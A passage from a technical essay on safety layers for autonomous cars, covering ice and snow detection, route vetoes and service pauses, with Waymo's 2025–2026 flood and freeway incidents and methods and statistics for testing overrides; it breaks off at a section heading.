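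One way to reduce this drawback is to use the lower bound on grip to decide when to slow down and how much room to leave, but not to limit emergency braking in a straight line. The layer can then request full braking and let the anti-lock system adjust the force to the available grip. This doesn't solve the problem for swerves, because the layer has to choose a path the car can follow before the swerve begins.

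Caution also causes delays on roads that turn out to be dry. A car that drives 10 km at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes eight minutes longer and may hold up the traffic behind it. Slowing by the same amount for a single 200 m bridge that might be icy adds about ten seconds. Local evidence is therefore useful even when it is uncertain, because the layer can slow the car in a few places instead of across a whole city.

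### Black ice

Black ice is thin and transparent, so the road surface shows through and a camera may classify it as wet asphalt. If the safety layer then uses a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lower bound for a wet road in Svensson and Törngren's scheme, it calculates a stopping distance of about 32 m from 50 km/h. If the true coefficient is 0.1, the car needs 105 m.

The other methods can fail at the same time. A cruising car's tyres slip too little for a reliable measurement of grip, and a short icy patch may end before a slower classifier reports it. Other vehicles may have crossed the patch without braking, and so without detecting the ice. A weather station a few kilometres away may be on a sunnier stretch of road.

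Combining evidence helps because the conditions that produce black ice are easier to detect than the ice itself. If a road looks wet and its surface temperature is near or below freezing, it could be icy, and the layer should use the friction range for ice until it has better evidence. A dry-looking road is harder to judge because frost or a very thin film of ice may not be visible. After a cold, damp night, the layer can slow the car before it reaches a bridge. If even the reduced speed would be unsafe, the remaining option is to keep the car off that road.

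### Snow on and in front of the sensors

A persistence rule can remove many of the false lidar returns from falling snow, because a flake rarely stays in one place.

Suppose the path ahead consists of 1,000 small cells, and in each scan a snowflake has a 5% chance of causing a return from any given cell. If the layer brakes whenever a cell is occupied in three consecutive scans, it will get about 0.125 false confirmations per scan, or more than one a second at ten scans a second. Requiring five consecutive scans reduces that to about one every five minutes. The two extra scans take 0.2 s, so a car moving at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 m before the layer brakes.

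This calculation assumes that flakes in successive scans are unrelated. Snow thrown up by a lorry can hang in the same part of the lane for several scans and look like a solid object. The layer then needs other evidence, such as radar or the shape of the cluster, and should slow the car while the evidence is unclear. Even one false emergency stop every five minutes would be far too many.

Snow on the sensor itself causes the opposite error, because a covered lidar window may produce no returns from a real obstacle. The software must therefore distinguish a blocked view from an empty road. When part of the view is blocked, the layer should reduce d in the speed formula. If the blocked part covers the lane directly ahead, the car may have to stop.

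Snow can also hide lane markings. Lidar images in *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) show the same Finnish roads with clear markings in October and partly buried ones in January. The strength of the lidar return can reveal patches of snow and ice, but the car still has to work out where its lane is. If it places the lane too close to the edge of the road, it may brake for a harmless snowbank. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Tracking the Invisible*, combine thermal and colour images to find wheel tracks on snow-covered roads. These tracks offer better traction and show that another vehicle has already passed, though they may not follow the marked lane.

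### What operators have shown in winter

Waymo has published the most about driving in snow, but most of the evidence comes from the company itself. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. According to Waymo, its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surfaces, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The sensors have heating and automatic cleaning, and the cars share information about road conditions with the rest of the local fleet.

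These features match several of the measures needed on low-friction roads, but the company's account gives no error rates for recognising ice, no friction estimates and no count of skids or interventions by test drivers. The distance driven is also short for a safety claim. Even 50,000 snowy miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate was below about one per 17,000 miles in that mix of conditions.

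Press reports from the following winter confirm some of the testing. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes footage Waymo released from six locations. The Philadelphia clip showed a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while conditions were harder in New York, Denver and Detroit. The autonomous tests in Philadelphia had a driver on board. These reports don't measure the safety of the testing, because selected footage can show that a car completed a particular drive but not how often it failed on others.

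Waymo's test cars may have gained less winter experience in Denver than the company expected. Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, reports that the season there was warm and dry, and that the cars had people in the driver's seat. Waymo said experience from snowier cities would benefit the whole fleet. That is plausible for recognising snow, but experience elsewhere doesn't show how well the cars handle Denver's bridges, slopes and road treatment.

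Waymo began public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026, before the winter weather arrived (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). The Los Angeles Times later reported that the company was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions (*Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*). The launch is therefore not evidence that its driverless cars can safely carry passengers on ice.

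## Overruling the route: road exclusions, detours and service pauses

A safety layer can brake for a pedestrian or a fallen branch once the car has detected it, but by the time the car detects ice, flood water or a closed stretch of motorway, there may be no good action left. Deep water can stall a car or carry it away, and its depth is hard to judge from the surface. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explains that self-driving cars typically struggle to estimate how deep a puddle is.

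Stopping at the water's edge also has limits. At 40 mph on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car needs about 50 m to stop, so the layer has to recognise from that distance that the water is too deep. The car is then stationary in the road, and the water may still be rising. On a motorway, a car that reaches closed lanes cannot turn round. As with the icy bridge, the layer has to veto the route at an earlier junction.

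The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are as follows.

| Response | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | The car keeps its route but drives more slowly | Seconds or minutes |
| Excluded road segment | The operator or the safety layer closes one stretch in the car's map | None for cars that can use a parallel street |
| Detour | The car takes a longer way round the closed stretch | Minutes, plus the risk on the other road |
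| Refusal of the trip | The car declines the passenger because no route is acceptable | The passenger needs other transport |
| Recall of the fleet | The operator calls every car in the area off the road | Every trip in the area |

A speed cap helps on ice because a slower car needs far less room to stop, but it only slows a car's entry into deep water. Calling a fleet in is more clearly named a "service pause" than a "recall", because in a safety recall under US law, a manufacturer reports a defect and remedies it, often while the cars stay in service.

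### The price of the icy bridge

This example returns to the bridge that may be icy, with simpler invented figures. Crossing it saves 6 minutes, worth $2 to the passenger. A crash costs $100,000. If the bridge is icy, the chance of a crash is 1 in 2,000. For now, we assume that the dry bridge and the detour carry no risk.

On an icy bridge, the expected cost of a crash is $100,000/2,000 = $50. If the probability of ice is p, the expected cost of crossing is 50p dollars, and the detour is the better choice when

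50p > 2

or p > 4%. At a 10% chance of ice, the bridge costs $5 in expected crashes and saves $2 of time.

The 4% threshold depends on the figures used to calculate it. If deaths raise the average cost of a crash to $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

A speed cap changes the threshold too. Suppose that crossing slowly takes one extra minute, worth $0.33, and cuts the chance of a crash on ice to 1 in 20,000. The slow crossing then costs 0.33 + 5p dollars. The car should cross at normal speed when the chance of ice is below 0.7%, cross slowly between 0.7% and 33%, and take the detour above 33%. These thresholds assume that slowing down makes the crossing ten times safer. If the most likely crash is another vehicle sliding into the car from behind, a lower speed may help little.

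The detour has its own risks. If its extra length and bends add a 1 in 200,000 chance of an ordinary crash, that adds $0.50 to its expected cost and raises the original 4% threshold to 5%. More seriously, the weather that freezes the bridge may also freeze the detour. If the detour carries a crash risk of 1 in 2,500 whenever the bridge is icy, its expected crash cost is then $40. The detour saves only $10 when there is ice, and the threshold rises to 20%. If both roads are equally dangerous, no forecast of ice can justify the detour, although it may justify cancelling the trip.

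### A price on risk or a limit

The calculation puts a price on risk and adds it to the cost of the route, as the primary planner's cost function does. A safety layer could instead apply a hard limit and reject any route whose chance of a crash exceeds a fixed value. With a limit of 1 in 50,000, the layer would close the bridge above a 4% chance of ice, the same threshold at which the price makes the detour worthwhile. If the detour were longer or shorter, the two rules would close the bridge at different chances of ice.

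| Extra time for the detour | Chance of ice | Expected crash cost by the bridge | Cost of the delay | Choice with a price | Choice with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10% | $5 | $2 | Detour | Detour |
| 30 minutes | 10% | $5 | $10 | Bridge | Detour |
| 1 minute | 2% | $1 | $0.33 | Detour | Bridge |

If the detour takes 30 minutes, a planner that weighs risk against travel time may cross the bridge even when the risk exceeds a fixed limit. If the detour takes 1 minute and the risk is within the limit, a planner that takes the fastest permitted route crosses the bridge, even though the short detour would avoid a real risk.

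Using a price also means that one person's hurry can put others in more danger. If the software valued a passenger's time at $200 an hour instead of $20, the car would take the bridge as long as the chance of ice was no more than 40%. A cyclist on the bridge would share the risk and gain nothing. This is a good argument for a limit on risk that applies however highly the software values the passenger's time.

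However, a limit on each trip does not keep the total number of crashes low. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) gives the company's figure of 500,000 trips a week. If every trip carried the maximum allowed crash risk of 1 in 50,000, the fleet would average ten crashes a week. The rules work better together, with the safety layer enforcing the limit and the planner still penalizing any risk below it.

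The safety layer also needs a plan for when no route meets the limit. The car can refuse a trip before it starts, but once it is carrying a passenger through freezing rain, it has to compare the remaining roads with stopping where it is and take the least dangerous option.

### How far ahead to check

Either rule has to act before the car passes the last turning. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests a monitor designed for this. In its tests, a mission consists of checkpoints the car must visit, a goal, restricted regions it must avoid, and a fuel budget. The monitor predicts, over a look-ahead horizon of H decision steps, whether the car will stay safe and can still complete the mission. If the monitor rejects a command, a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

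The researchers injected faulty commands into a driving simulator, such as one to enter a restricted region. Over 108 runs, 44% of missions succeeded without the monitor and 73% with it. Restricted-region violations fell from 31% of runs to 15%. A Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety, detected none of the mission faults. Another monitor, which checked the mission rules only against the car's current state, detected some faults but usually too late, and missions still succeeded in only 44% of runs.

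The researchers then varied the horizon. The last two columns of the table come from separate runs without injected faults, where a false rejection means vetoing a command that would have worked.

| Horizon H | Success with faults | Fallbacks per run with faults | False rejections | Success without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.77 | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.36 | 2% | 67% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.19 | 8% | 83% |
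| 6 | 73% | 5.52 | 11% | 67% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.46 | 2% | 100% |

They recommend a horizon of 4 as the best compromise between success, fallbacks, false rejections and running cost, but 8 does better overall in their own results. A horizon of 8 has a quarter as many false rejections as 4, a slightly higher success rate with faults, no failed missions without faults, and a lower running cost (0.75 against 0.85). A horizon of 4 has a higher detection rate, 86% against 75%, and slightly fewer fallbacks in the runs with faults.

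The case for a horizon of 8 is not strong either. Every success rate without faults is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs at each setting. The gap between 83% and 100% could then come from a single run. False rejections also rise steadily up to a horizon of 6 and then drop sharply, which seems more like chance than an effect of looking further ahead. The results support a horizon of at least 4, because the success rate with faults jumps at 4 and hardly changes after that.

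On a real road, the minimum horizon should depend on the road layout. Suppose each step covers 200 m and the last turning before the bridge is 1 km from it. A monitor with a horizon of four steps checks 800 m ahead, so it would let the car pass the turning and detect the bridge only afterwards. It needs a horizon of at least five steps, even if four performed well in the simulator.

The researchers analysed 30 missions that failed despite the monitor. In all of them, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, and missing or late detection played a part in only nine. Slowing down in lane does not put a car on another route to its destination, so a route veto should prompt the planner to find a new route while one still exists.

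### Where the probability of ice comes from

The safety layer can veto a route using the same forecasts, road-weather stations and reports from other cars that it uses to limit speed on ice, but sometimes none of these sources covers the bridge itself.

Weather stations are often at airports, so a street several kilometres away may have quite different weather. A large fleet can fill some of these gaps. In a 2022 company post quoted by techyes (2022), Waymo described using its cars as mobile weather stations. The cars could detect drizzle that the local weather radar missed, and the company used the resulting map to see where conditions were getting worse or better.

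All of this information goes out of date quickly, as the January 2026 ice storm in Austin, Texas, shows. At 4 a.m. on 27 January, ice covered parts of most major roads, and officials expected the roads to be clear by midday, according to City of Austin's *Overnight Winter Storm Response Updates from Austin-Travis County Emergency Operations Center* (2026). By the afternoon, temperatures had reached the upper 40s to low 50s Fahrenheit, but City of Austin's *Winter Storm Response Operations Wind Down, City Returns to Normal Operations* (2026) warned that meltwater could refreeze overnight, especially in places that had got little sun. A car still relying on the 4 a.m. report at lunchtime would have avoided clear roads, while one relying on the afternoon's conditions could have driven onto new ice that night.

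A simple model gives each reading an expiry time. Suppose a sensor finds the bridge wet but free of ice, and that ice forms at a constant rate of r per hour. After t hours, the probability of ice is

p = 1 − e^(−rt)

If r is 0.05, the probability reaches the 4% threshold after 49 minutes. If the temperature is falling fast and r is 0.5, it takes only five minutes. A fixed rule such as "trust readings for an hour" would be too strict on a mild evening and dangerous on a freezing one.

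### When to reopen a road

The bridge should not reopen just because a report of ice has expired. Without fresh evidence, the probability of ice returns to the estimate based on the forecast and surface temperature, and that estimate may still be above 4%.

The layer should also use hysteresis, for example by closing the bridge at 4% and reopening it at 2%. At 2%, each detour costs $2 and avoids $1 of expected crash cost, so keeping the bridge closed until then loses at most $1 a trip. The first cars across can drive slowly and report the grip they find.

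Traffic on a road is weak evidence that the road is safe, because a fire engine may have good reason to accept a risk that a taxi should refuse. During the Austin storm, the City of Austin said crews were treating critical roads to make them passable for emergency responders, and urged everyone else to avoid travel.

### The San Antonio flood

The best-documented cases of self-driving cars failing to avoid a dangerous road surface in time involve water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

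The perception system worked at least partly here, but the software chose the wrong override when it only slowed the car for a road that might be impassable. Waymo does not explain this choice in its filing. One plausible reason is that most standing water is harmless, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would make many unnecessary stops and could be hit from behind.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Its safety board decided on the recall four days later. The interim remedy excluded road segments so that the cars would have to judge water on the road less often, but it did not improve their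 ability to do so.

The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, and the regulator required Waymo to describe it in an amended report, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

### Atlanta: flooding before the warning

The interim remedy proved insufficient on 20 May, when another empty Waymo car got stuck in deep water in Midtown Atlanta. According to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*, the company said that the storm had developed rapidly and that the car stopped there before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory. Quartz (2026) reports that the car stood in the road for about an hour. The April restrictions applied to higher-speed roads, so they may not have covered this street.

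A journalist riding in a different Waymo that day told WSB-TV that her car got through one pool of water, then hit another a few minutes later without slowing as much as she expected, and left her stranded. Flooding on one street makes flooding on nearby low streets much more likely, so the first pool should have raised the estimated risk for the whole neighbourhood. An operator could respond to such an encounter by closing the surrounding roads to all its cars within seconds, without waiting for an official warning.

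That response would also cause false alarms, because a blocked drain can flood a single junction while the next street stays dry. But closing a few streets for half an hour causes little disruption, so the evidence for it can be much weaker than for a citywide pause.

### Pausing a whole service

Waymo's documented flood pauses fall into two groups, those that followed a stranded car and those that came before one.

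| Start of pause | Area | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Official flash flood warning |
| Late April 2026 | San Antonio | Car swept into a creek |
| May 2026 | Atlanta | Car stuck in a flooded street |
| May 2026 | Austin, Dallas and Houston | Forecast of severe weather |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flooded streets and stranded cars |
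| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast storms and exceptionally high tides |

Waymo told users in its app that it had paused service at Christmas because of the official warning, according to Small (2025) in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*. San Antonio was still without service when Waymo stopped service in the other Texas cities in May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. AccuWeather reports that Waymo also paused service in Nashville that month.

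On 18 November, Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), but it suspended the service only after 11 a.m. Central San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain that day, nearly its average for all of November. The mayor counted at least five cars stranded in flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff needed half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

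Running fewer cars reduces the number that can get stuck but doesn't keep the rest away from water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking junctions, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. If some of them stopped by design, they avoided the San Antonio error but obstructed traffic instead. A car that detects water would do better to stop short of it and turn back, but it needs a dry road to return by.

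Service resumed the next morning. At 4 a.m. on 23 November, five days after the strandings, Waymo paused again, this time before the storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists its reasons as severe rain forecasts, king tides (the highest tides of the year) and public safety advisories. The Los Angeles Times reports that city officials had also asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and that Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. Waymo was thus considering the harm a stopped car does to others, which a calculation based only on crashes would leave out.

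The later forecast was for less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. There was still reason to pause service, because the tides could flood low-lying roads with little or no rain. Tides are also much easier to predict than storms, so an operator can mark the exposed coastal streets days ahead and use the rain forecast mainly to decide about the rest of the city.

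Pausing the whole service is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the value of the trips it loses. In an invented example, a one-day pause loses 12,000 trips worth $5 each, or $60,000. If the fleet runs and the streets flood, five cars get stuck, and each causes $50,000 of harm through damage, recovery and blocked traffic, for a total of $250,000. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the chance of flooding exceeds 60,000/250,000, or 24%.

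Now suppose the operator can close just the flood-prone streets, which costs $3,000 in lost or longer trips. If its flood map is accurate enough for these closures to prevent four of the five strandings, they are worthwhile above a 1.5% chance of flooding. Pausing the rest of the service would cost another $57,000 and prevent only $50,000 of harm, so it would not be worthwhile even if flooding were certain. If the map is poor and the closures prevent only one stranding, the full pause becomes worthwhile above about a 29% chance of flooding.

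A citywide pause is therefore partly a substitute for knowing which streets will flood. After Atlanta and the November strandings, Waymo had good reason to doubt that it could identify those streets. The figures also exclude injuries, and counting even a small chance of a passenger drowning would lower every threshold.

### Ice and snow

Waymo has paused service for flooding, but no comparable pause for ice or snow is confirmed. The closest documented case is the storm that threatened Atlanta in January 2026, when forecasters expected up to an inch of ice. On the Friday afternoon before the storm arrived, Waymo had not changed its service and promised to adjust as needed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). May Mobility, a competitor whose vehicles carried a standby operator, was also waiting but said it would suspend operations if necessary.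 Georgia's governor had asked all drivers to stay off the roads from Saturday evening.

Waiting on Friday afternoon was reasonable because the ice warning did not begin until the next day. The cars needed to be off the road before the first bridge froze, and public reports do not show whether they were. Waymo later told Fish that its experience that winter included freezing rain across the Northeast, but that does not show when it would stop carrying passengers.

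### California closes the freeways

Regulators, as well as operators, can veto a route. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. Waymo responded that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

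The lack of a collision is weak reassurance when workers on foot are present. Three cars entered the same zone, which shows that a fleet can repeat an error, since cars with the same software and map are likely to make the same choice. If the first car had reported the closure and the fleet had acted on it at once, the other two might have taken an earlier exit.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads. In June it filed a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that either failed to recognise a construction zone or drove into one because it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. As an interim remedy, Waymo again restricted where the cars could drive.

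By November, Waymo was again offering freeway rides in five metropolitan areas, and its cars entered work zones again. It is unclear whether Waymo had installed a final fix by then. Either way, it had lifted its own restriction before the cars could reliably stay out of work zones.

After the ban, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market but continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action works. A weather pause can end when the water drains, but a car that fails to recognise construction zones has to be fixed.

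California's new rules also provide for much shorter closures. During a public safety incident, officials can declare a zone that autonomous vehicles may not enter, and any already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This gives a fleet an official closure to act on, but if the only way out is flooded, a car that obeys the order literally would drive into the water. The safety layer should check the exit route as it would any other and, if no exit is safe, keep the car where it is and tell the officials.

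## Testing whether the veto works

No single test can show that a safety layer works, or that a correction to one, such as Waymo's, does. Developers can stage plenty of hazards on a track, but they need public roads to test the car in ordinary traffic, where hazards are rare. They therefore need a sequence of tests, starting with the cheapest and safest.

### From a list of hazards to the open road

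The developers first specify which hazards the layer must catch and how early. "Brake for obstacles" is too vague to test. For the car at night, a testable requirement is that at 50 km/h on a dry road, the layer must command full braking at least 21 m before any solid object taller than 20 cm in the car's path. Each hazard also needs a harmless counterpart that produces similar sensor readings, because a layer that always braked would pass a test containing only hazards.

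| Hazard | Harmless counterpart | What the layer must do about the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Person lying in the lane | Plastic bag in the lane | Stop short of the person |
| Pedestrian walking into the lane | Pedestrian who stops at the kerb | Slow early, then stop if needed |
| Stopped car in the lane on a bend | Parked car beside the lane on a bend | Stop without leaving the lane |
| Icy bridge | Wet bridge well above freezing | Slow down before the bridge or avoid it |
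| Deep flood water | Shallow puddle | Take another road |

Next, the developers replay recorded drives through the layer's software. Replay takes little effort, and they can repeat it exactly after every change. But the recorded events stay the same even when the layer issues a veto, and ordinary driving contains few real hazards.

Simulation supplies more hazards and lets the car respond to them. Pan and colleagues also ran each simulated encounter with no braking, to find out whether it was dangerous, and with the earliest possible braking, to find out whether a collision was avoidable. The mix of encounters also matters, because a test with few harmless ones gives an imprecise false-alarm rate. The results of their 18 harmless car-following trials are compatible with a rate anywhere from 6% to 48%.

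A track test then checks what simulators imitate poorly, such as sensor returns, the build-up of brake force and tyre grip. It should include low-friction surfaces. At 80 km/h, a car needs about 25 m to stop on a surface with a friction coefficient of 1.02, the value in the official US test, but about 250 m on polished ice. Testers should also have the car drive from dry road onto ice, because a cruising car has trouble measuring grip. The important results are the car's speed when it reaches the ice and the error in its friction estimate.

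After that, the layer runs on public roads without control of the brakes. It processes live sensor data and records every veto it would have made. Engineers can then count the false alarms triggered by real litter, spray and shadows. The test reveals much less about missed hazards, because the planner or a human driver deals with most of them first. It also cannot show whether an override would have caused a rear-end crash.

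Finally, the developers let the layer overrule the car, starting with mild overrides at low speeds and a safety driver on board. They need to keep measuring after launch, because rare faults may appear only in a large fleet. NHTSA's phantom-braking investigations, for example, concern vehicles that customers were already driving. The developers should set the pass mark for each stage before it starts, since it's easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.

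### What to measure

Suppose the developers simulate 10,000 encounters. If the car never brakes, 1,000 of them end in a collision, and braking as early as possible would prevent 800 of those. The safety layer prevents 720, or 90% of the avoidable collisions. It also brakes in 45 of the 9,000 harmless encounters, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In three of those 45, the car behind runs into the self-driving car. The layer therefore reduces the number of collisions by 717.

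The 0.5% false-alarm rate is per harmless encounter. To convert it into false alarms per kilometre, the developers need to know how many such encounters a car has per kilometre, which they can learn only by driving on real roads.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions caught | Avoidable collisions prevented ÷ all avoidable collisions | Counting a brake command that came too late |
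| False alarms per kilometre | Needless vetoes ÷ distance, with separate figures for hard and gentle braking | Combining motorways and city streets |
| Delay of the veto | Time from the first usable sensor data to the command | Starting the clock only when the software recognises an emergency |
| Harm caused by the override | Crashes and injuries that happen with the layer but not without it | Simulating a road with no traffic behind |
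| Trips lost | Trips refused or abandoned ÷ all trips, plus the average delay | Ignoring the people whom a stopped car blocks |

A developer can improve almost any one of these figures by making another worse, so a test report should give all five for the same version of the software.

### Safety gain, remaining hazard and lost availability

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) evaluates monitors with three measures that show part of this trade-off. The monitors are designed to predict when a camera-based object detector will miss something, based on the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and the image quality. The team's own monitor is "fuzzy", meaning a scene can belong to a category to some degree.

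Each image gets a safety score of 0 if the detector makes an error and the monitor stays silent, and 1 otherwise. It gets a mission score of 0 if the monitor raises an alarm without an error, and 1 otherwise. Comparing the average scores with and without the monitor gives three quantities:

- safety gain = errors caught ÷ all images
- residual hazard = errors missed ÷ all images
- availability cost = false alarms ÷ all images

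The next table gives the results for hazardous errors, which here means failing to detect a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

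According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor improved safety more than the others while keeping the system available. These figures do not support the claim about safety. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous errors, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done equally well, with no false alarms. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little room to improve safety because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable. That may be so, but even random guessing caught some of the remaining errors.

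The neural network caught most of the hazardous errors but raised a false alarm on more than three-quarters of the images, so a car with this monitor would hardly ever drive itself. The formula used to set the alarm threshold implies that the network is worth using only if a missed hazard does more than 160 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The differences between the monitors are also uncertain. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, because together they cover all the hazardous errors. In the table, the total varies from 0.38% to 0.57%, or about 9 to 13 of the roughly 2,300 test images. The monitors were apparently not all scored on the same errors, and a dozen errors would be too few to rank them reliably even if they had been.

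Counting images can also give a misleading crash rate. In a separate calculation, Salvi and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 m, that the detector misses it in 23% of images, and that every miss causes a crash. Those assumptions imply a crash every 2.2 km. But in the scenario they describe, a crash requires 14 misses in a row. The tracking software drops the stopped car after nine misses, and the collision happens after five more.

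A dark car that the detector misses in one image is still dark in the next, so the misses are not independent. If they were, 14 in a row would happen about once in a billion attempts. The true rate lies between that figure and the miss rate for a single image, and testers can find it only by counting whole encounters instead of single images.

### Deciding which vetoes were right

A recording of a necessary stop can look much like one of a needless stop, because neither shows a crash. In simulation, developers can rerun the encounter without the veto to see what would have happened, but on the road they have to estimate it. Replays of recorded drives have the same problem, because the driver in the recording may have braked too.

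Betschinske and Peters replaced this judgement with a rule. When their emergency-braking program predicts a collision, the method moves an imaginary car along the path that the recorded car went on to drive. The imaginary car keeps the acceleration assumed in the prediction, as if the driver had noticed nothing, while the other road user moves exactly as in the recording. If the two touch within the prediction period of up to five seconds, the method labels the braking necessary. Otherwise, it labels it a false alarm.

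For example, a car is doing 50 km/h, and a van is turning across its lane 20 m ahead. Without braking, the imaginary car would reach the van's path in 1.4 s. If the recording shows the van clearing the lane after 1.2 s, the braking was a false alarm, even if the real driver braked as well. If the van took 1.6 s, the braking was necessary.

The program produced 358 brake events from the drone recordings. The researchers left out 108 in which one of the tracks ended too early and 46 with possible errors in the data or the labelling. Of the remaining 204, the method classed 36 as necessary and 168, or 82%, as false alarms. This percentage does not apply to commercial systems, because the braking program was deliberately simple.

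Three labellers with a background in automotive engineering then judged the same events from overhead replays. All three gave the same overall rating in 73% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. Researchers generally require more than 0.80 for strong agreement. On a five-point scale, the labellers differed from the rule by an average of 0.31 points and from each other by 0.35 to 0.44. One labeller, who often chose hesitant answers, differed more from the rule than from either colleague.

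This shows that the rule is at least as consistent as people, but not that it's correct. The labellers had no view from inside the car, so they were guessing what would have happened.

Betschinske and Peters designed the method so that any mistake would be to call a necessary brake a false alarm. Their results suggest it also calls some false alarms necessary. In 21 of the 36 "necessary" events, at least one labeller was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of those, changing the car's acceleration by much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision. An attentive driver might make such a small correction without thinking, so emergency braking was hardly necessary.

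Of the 168 events classed as false alarms, 15 had at least one labeller who was neutral or disagreed, and all 15 involved passing close to another road user. The researchers suggest adding a measure of each situation's urgency. Until then, they recommend using the rule as a first pass or a consistency check, not as a full replacement for human labelling. Developers could let the rule sort the events and have people review the close passes and the collisions that a slight change of speed would have avoided.

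### How far a car has to drive

Suppose that false hard brakes happen at random, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is

e^(−rn)

If false hard brakes occur independently at a constant average rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a car drives n kilometres without a false hard brake, its developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one per 100,000 km, they need to drive about 300,000 km without a false hard brake, or farther if any occur.

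| False hard brakes during the test | Distance needed to show fewer than one per 100,000 km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 km |
| 1 | 474,000 km |
| 2 | 630,000 km |
| 3 | 775,000 km |

One car driving 300 km a day would need 1,000 days to cover 300,000 km, while a fleet of 50 would need 20.

A good layer can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 300,000 km without a false hard brake. A layer whose true rate is one per 200,000 km, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of passing. At one per million kilometres, the chance is 74%. Developers should therefore plan a longer test that allows for a few false alarms. They should not keep extending a failed test until it passes, because that gives a bad layer repeated chances to pass by luck.

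The calculation applies only to the conditions in the test. If 3,000 of the 300,000 km were on snow, the test shows only that the rate on snow is below one per 1,000 km. Fifty cars repeating the same quiet route also provide less evidence than their total distance suggests.

The same arithmetic applies to missed hazards, with hazards counted instead of kilometres. The layer has to catch 300 out of 300 to show that it misses fewer than one in 100. If a car meets a real emergency once every 20,000 km, meeting 300 would take 6 million km of driving. Developers therefore have to measure misses mainly on tracks and in simulation, though they can measure false alarms on the road. The 300 hazards must also differ from one another, since repeating one simulated pedestrian 300 times mostly tests the same case.

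### What a software change does to the evidence

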